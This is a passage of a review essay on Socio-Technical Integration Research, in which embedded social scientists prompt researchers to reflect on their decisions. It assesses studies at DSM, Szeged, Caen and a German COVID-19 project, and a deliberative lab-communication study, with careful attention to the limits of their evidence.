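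Still, the project did lean towards usefulness. Fisher told the students that one of their goals was to "give the lie" to the idea that social scientists slow research down, and in his closing summary he advertised a treatment process that one laboratory had shortened by nearly fifteen hours. A student with that goal has little reason to pursue a question that might stop an experiment.

Schuurbiers's published evidence is most relevant to whether the laboratory's aims go unquestioned. The mouse gene is a weak case because the researcher had already chosen it when the subject came up. The conversation brought out an ethical reason ("You put a piece of human in a micro-organism") but did not change the decision. He had discussed only technical reasons with his supervisors.

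In conversations about the purpose of research, all eight participants said that society benefits from research, but they had trouble saying how it would benefit from theirs. They defended free academic inquiry against demands for social relevance, although private organisations paid for most of their projects and expected practical results. When Schuurbiers asked one of them how a funder should choose between projects, the researcher said that politicians should decide, as the voice of the people. Schuurbiers then asked whether he would quit if most Europeans rejected genetic modification. "Probably not like that", he replied, and after some hesitation he said he would follow whoever had a good argument.

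Here a researcher is examining the assumptions behind his own work, so a STIR study can prompt that kind of reflection. But Schuurbiers went beyond the protocol. He believed that scientists have a duty to reflect critically on their research, and he introduced his own ethical questions, which he says the Colorado study had not aimed to do. His results are therefore better evidence of what a determined philosopher can do with the protocol in twelve weeks than of what the protocol itself does. He also found that researchers were willing to discuss the purpose of their work only once they saw that the visits helped them with it. He adds that an embedded scholar is a guest who cannot let criticism spoil the relationship and has no "jurisdiction" if a serious disagreement arises, a point he credits to Stavrianakis.

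None of Schuurbiers's four researchers is reported to have changed what they were working on as a result. The project came closest to such a change in an American laboratory, where the philosopher Federica Lucivero noticed that the group was justifying its long-term research with two contradictory visions. When she presented this to the group, the director conceded that there might be a tension and suggested it might soon be time to reconsider the agenda. Fisher and Guston do not say whether the group did so.

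Stavrianakis's objection therefore holds, but in a weaker form. The method allows a scholar to question a laboratory's aims but does not require it, and it gives the scholar little power to follow up. Wynne finds Schuurbiers's results promising but warns that without second-order reflection, conversations in the laboratory may simply reinforce the commitments already built into the research, including those of industry. He proposes similar exercises with funders and other groups that influence what laboratories do. That would suit the case in Basel, where the companies that had stopped investing in antibiotics had more say over the drug's future than Giovanni did.

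## How the method spread and what later studies found

Fisher trained the ten doctoral students at the STIR project's workshops, but the method would not spread far if only he could teach it. In training slides, Nádas and Dezső in Hungary named Fisher as the STIR trainer but predicted that by 2020 anyone with a social science degree could run a study in any natural science laboratory "by following a list of points".

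Interreg Danube, a European Union programme, supported a regional version of STIR called D-STIR. In advice on how to invite researchers, the project team wrote that "natural scientists can only think by means of mathematical formulae or differential equations", and that human and environmental factors do not exist for them. Fisher had started from nearly the opposite assumption, that social considerations already shape laboratory decisions without anyone noticing. A visitor who shared the Danube team's view could easily assume that scientists who say little about such considerations know nothing about them.

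People still wanted more than a list of points. In 2022, organisers from seven countries, including Fisher, held monthly online seminars on studies sent to participants in advance. Every second Friday, newcomers could also try the method with experienced colleagues. Schuurbiers, Conley, Ellwood and Miorin presented their laboratory work. In August, Juan Carlos García and Cristian Puga-González presented "Unveiling an Incarceration Triad", a working paper on STIR and science, technology and innovation policy in Mexico.

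The organisers of the STIR seminars count over 80 studies worldwide but do not list them. Fisher's earlier, smaller tally included studies that made little or no use of the protocol, so this one may too. Yaddanapudi and colleagues cite no particular study for the method's use in artificial intelligence.

### A biotechnology company in Delft

Companies carry out most research and development in Europe and the United States, but the early studies took place mainly in universities. *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry* (Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer, 2012) describes a trial at DSM, a Dutch multinational in health, nutrition and materials. DSM assigned five researchers to the study, though any of them could have refused. They were designing a process in which micro-organisms would make a component from renewable materials instead of petroleum.

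Over the winter of 2009–10, Steven Flipse met each of the researchers for ten weekly sessions, with an interview before and after. He kept the four parts of the protocol but asked the researchers to consider each part from an economic perspective as well as a technical and a social one.

In the first interview, in October, the project's lead geneticist said he had encountered no ethical issues in the previous twelve months. Three months later he readily mentioned that people might object to genetically modified organisms, which he had been making all along. He almost certainly knew about the controversy in October but had probably not connected it with his own work.

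The business department had stopped him from presenting a poster at a conference, although he thought other scientists should know about the work and might improve it. While discussing this with Flipse, he began to consider the company's commercial reasons and decided to lobby to present the following year. By the last interview, he had permission to speak. He explained that the company needed to convince the market that its process was greener than a rival one.

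Flipse and colleagues classify the geneticist's new way of arguing as deliberate modulation, which seems generous. He had wanted to present his results from the start. Sustainability gave him a better way to persuade his managers, but Flipse and colleagues do not report that he changed an experiment because of it. It is also unclear whose argument worked, because Flipse had discussed the matter with the executives himself.

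The lead researcher in fermentation took a more tangible step by organising a symposium for colleagues on communicating results, including sustainability. The evidence for the other three is weaker. One concluded that an independent body should check the company's sustainability calculations, a check DSM was already arranging.

Flipse also asked whether the sessions were part of the job or something extra. Four of the five participants had called them extra beforehand, and Flipse and colleagues counted all five as regarding them as part of the job afterwards. They take this as a sign that companies could make such reflection routine. The answers are less clear. The geneticist said that talking to Flipse for an hour every week had been "a lot of fun", but enjoying the sessions does not mean continuing to ask the same questions after Flipse left. The quality controller, who had counted the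 sessions as work from the beginning, now said that they "could be part of my work" but not for everybody.

DSM's managers saw the value for individuals but had hoped for a more general benefit to the company. Wynne had called for similar exercises beyond the laboratory. Flipse and colleagues replied that their participants were already one level above bench researchers, because they direct laboratory work more than they do it. The participants still ranked some way below the executives who decided whether the geneticist could speak in public.

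### Students in Szeged and Phoenix

Lukovics, Fisher and Udvari concluded from an early Hungarian study with working researchers that the method needs tailoring to each country. Lukovics, Udvari and colleagues then adapted it for teaching at the University of Szeged and reported the work in *Raising Awareness of Researchers-in-the-Making Toward Responsible Research and Innovation* (2019).

Seven volunteers, all master's students in molecular bionics, met as a group for twelve weeks in autumn 2016. They had little or no research experience and no daily research decisions to discuss, so each week one student gave a short talk on an existing technology or practice, such as aerosol sprays, animal testing or the Takata car airbag. The group then used the protocol to work out its original aim, the main decision points, the alternatives and the unexpected side effects. Three investigators took part,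 each responsible for different social or ethical aspects. Over the same weeks, 49 chemistry students attended lectures on the economic, social and ethical sides of research.

Both groups rated the importance of these considerations before and after. In the discussion group, ratings rose for economic and ethical aspects but stayed the same for environmental and social ones. The larger change was in the students' reasoning, which went from intuition to answers supported by correct technical detail. Ratings also rose among the students who attended lectures. The share who gave ethics a central role in research went from 63 per cent to over 75 per cent, but these students could not explain why they now thought ethics mattered more.

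Lukovics and colleagues tentatively conclude that the method works better than traditional teaching. However, the groups differed in subject and size, and students were not randomly assigned to them. Seven people who discuss a topic with three teachers every week would probably get better at arguing about it under almost any teaching method, so the result can't be attributed to the protocol in particular.

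The adaptation also lost the main advantage of working midstream, because no student could alter the design of the Takata airbag. The participants admitted that they did not know how to use what they had learned in their practical work, though one had begun asking a laboratory director how he dealt with such questions.

The method can also be used to teach students while decisions about their projects are still open. In 2012 Schuurbiers followed the TU Delft iGEM team, a group of students, through their project for a synthetic biology competition. Pickering and Fisher (2026), in *Broadening Participation in STEM*, report on three computing students from a community college in Phoenix who were helping to bring a wireless network into the homes of high school pupils. One was writing set-up instructions. In his second session, while he could still change them, he made the modest observation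 that he should consider the pupil's perspective.

### Between hostile outsider and co-opted insider

Embedded scholars who keep pressing a point can look like adversaries, while those who always help may end up working for the laboratory. Stavrianakis had felt drawn towards being helpful in Basel. Smolka, Fisher and Hausstein (2020), in *From Affect to Action*, regard this tension as a lasting difficulty of the role and suggest that scholars can use their discomfort to find a balance between challenging and helping.

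Smolka and colleagues take the term "disconcertment" from Helen Verran, who studied science education in Nigeria. It means the unease, often physical, that people feel when something contradicts what they take for granted. Researchers seldom write about such moments. Smolka and colleagues argue that the unease can reveal that disciplines hold different assumptions, and that a scholar who notices it can use it to start a discussion.

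Their fullest case comes from Caen, France, where Mareike Smolka joined a team of neuroscientists from September to December 2018. The team was comparing the effects of meditation and English lessons on 137 healthy older people. In one test, participants lay in a brain scanner and watched silent video clips, some mild and some highly emotional, of people suffering.

Smolka frowned as she watched the clips from the next room. The most emotional ones seemed to show disabled people, malnourished dark-skinned toddlers, and women in headscarves crying in a ruined city. She told the doctoral student running the test that the test appeared to equate suffering with disability and with life in poorer parts of the world.

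The student replied that the clips came from news programmes and documentaries, that an ethics committee had approved the task and that other studies had used it. Most participants had not remarked on it either. For the doctoral students, ethics mainly meant taking care of the people in the scanner. Smolka kept raising the subject, and the neuroscientists eventually acknowledged that the selection could be a form of bias. They suggested adding clips showing suffering in other settings.

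This made Smolka uneasy again, because her moral objection had turned into a technical question about how to design a test. She changed her mind after the study, when she reread the transcripts and found that both doctoral students had come to describe recognizing bias as an ethical matter.

It is debatable whether she avoided being co-opted. She had originally worried about how the clips portrayed people, but the neuroscientists accepted her objection once they could treat it as a problem of measurement. Still, a wider range of clips would have helped with both problems, and a concern that affects a study's design has got further than one that remains a visitor's opinion. Smolka and colleagues count the team's readiness to allow for bias in the data analysis as deliberate modulation, but at that point it was only a plan, and they report no change to the clips or the analysis.

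Smolka's experience partly answers Stavrianakis's objection that the method reduced him to a mirror. She brought a concern of her own and stuck to it, but she did so by going beyond the protocol's questions, much as Schuurbiers had.

### Four COVID-19 researchers in Germany

Yaddanapudi and colleagues take a stricter view of the scholar's role. They write that the protocol prevents the scholar from introducing values or suggestions, because its questions draw out the participant's own.

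Their study took place in a large German project on technologies for deactivating the virus that causes COVID-19. Five early-career researchers joined, and one left after five weeks for lack of time. The other four, from virology, physics and engineering, completed twelve weekly sessions and answered the same questions in interviews before and after. The embedded scholar, a public health researcher, met everyone in person for the first session and toured their workplaces. Two of the five then continued in person and three online. In the online sessions, she could observe the researchers' expressions and tone of voice but not their laboratories.

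Yaddanapudi and colleagues follow one researcher, participant 4, most closely. In week 1, participant 4 said that public engagement would take time away from research ("I need to decrease my time in the lab") but also that it made the work meaningful. By week 2, participant 4 said that conversations with the public could help people trust the results, and that "scientific research is not just for yourself, it is for the world". In week 12, the researcher described "very nice reflections from the public" as encouraging, and promised to join the institute's open science day and design something for it.

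The paper presents this as a complete sequence from de facto through reflexive to deliberate modulation, but participant 4 had only announced a change, which falls short of the paper's own definition of deliberate modulation. If the researcher's view had already shifted by week 2, it was either very easy to change or less settled than the first interview suggested. The public's praise may have contributed more than the sessions to the enthusiasm in week 12, but the paper does not describe how participant 4 received it.

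Changes in what the four participants said are much easier to find than changes in what they did:

| Participant | What they said by the end | What they did during the study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public helps determine funding for science | Looked for ways to make the product more cost-effective |
| 2 | People in public spaces have a stake in the research; spending needs better planning in the next project | Began redistributing project funds within the research group |
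| 3 | Scientists must do their part in communicating, because people had been scared and angry | No act reported |
| 4 | Public engagement is a source of motivation; will join the open day | No act reported |

Participant 2's redistribution of funds is the clearest act. It came after the researcher reflected on their own part in managing the money, and it affected colleagues. Yaddanapudi and colleagues describe it in only a few lines and do not say how much money moved or what it paid for, so it is hard to tell whether the change served a wider social purpose or was simply better management. They conclude that such reflection can significantly improve the translation of research into public policy, though none of the changes they report involved a policy maker.

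### What this kind of study can show

The German study has the usual STIR design, and its main strength is its weekly record of every session, which shows when a researcher first raised an idea and what they said about it later. Readers can use the dates for participant 4 to question the study's interpretation, which they cannot do with Fisher's undated quotations from Colorado. Observing a few people closely is enough to show that a certain kind of change can happen and to describe how it unfolded.

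They are not enough to show how often it happens or what caused it. Over three months, early-career researchers gain experience and talk to colleagues whether or not anyone visits them. Yaddanapudi and colleagues concede that this ordinary development is difficult to separate from the effect of the sessions. Controls interviewed only at the beginning and the end, like those in Schuurbiers's study, could have shown how much answers change without the sessions.

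Another problem is that the scholar who runs the sessions also analyses them. During the study, she labels remarks as de facto, reflexive or deliberate, and she may use those labels to choose her next questions. The authors acknowledge that she may steer towards subjects that she thinks could prompt reflection. As in Colorado, the participants have weeks to learn which answers interest her.

The main safeguards are comparing transcripts, field notes and observations (triangulation) and checking interpretations with the participants. Each session ended with such a check, the participants read a draft of the article, and the scholar discussed her choices with other STIR researchers. These steps should catch misquotations and strained readings. They are less reliable for establishing whether the sessions caused a change, because a participant who enjoyed them may sincerely agree with the scholar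 that they did, and both may be wrong. Triangulation is also limited because much of the material comes from the scholar herself.

In *Deliberative Lab Communication and the Practice of Ethical Science*, Plemmons, Esterling and Gunsalus (2026) also studied whether structured conversation changes how laboratories work, but they used a very different method from STIR. They arranged a single discussion of about 90 minutes in each of 19 laboratories at the University of Illinois. The members, including the head of the laboratory, talked about how they managed their data, while a facilitator asked occasional questions but offered no advice. The research involved 107 people and included surveys two to three weeks before the discussion and about four months after it.

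Plemmons and colleagues did not assign laboratories at random to have the discussion or go without it. They borrowed a control group from an earlier randomised trial of a similar discussion at another university, and estimated the effect as a difference between two changes:

effect = (after − before, with the discussion) − (after − before, without it)

If ratings rose by five points at Illinois and by two among the controls, the estimated effect would be three points. Subtracting the controls' change adjusts for people answering differently just because time has passed or because they have seen the questions before. It cannot adjust for other events at Illinois during the study, since the controls were not there.

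The estimated effects were large. Participants rated discussion in their laboratories as about one standard deviation more respectful, and their understanding of the reasons for a data management plan as about one and a half standard deviations better. They also reported fewer disagreements. The estimate for whether people understood and followed the plan in their own work was less certain, because only those who knew their laboratory had a plan answered those questions.

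These are strong results for an hour and a half of talk, but they come from volunteers describing their own laboratories. Only about 5 per cent of the 968 laboratory heads invited expressed interest. The team did not measure behaviour, and nine of the twelve laboratories that supplied written plans from both before and after had not changed them.

Plemmons and colleagues therefore have better evidence than a typical STIR study that attitudes changed across a group, but much less evidence of what any one person did differently. They learned a little more about this from follow-up interviews more than a year after the discussions, although only nine people agreed to take part. One laboratory head described better arrangements for sharing equipment and storing data. A graduate student said that until they talked about the laboratory's plan, "we didn't really all agree that we needed to follow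 it."
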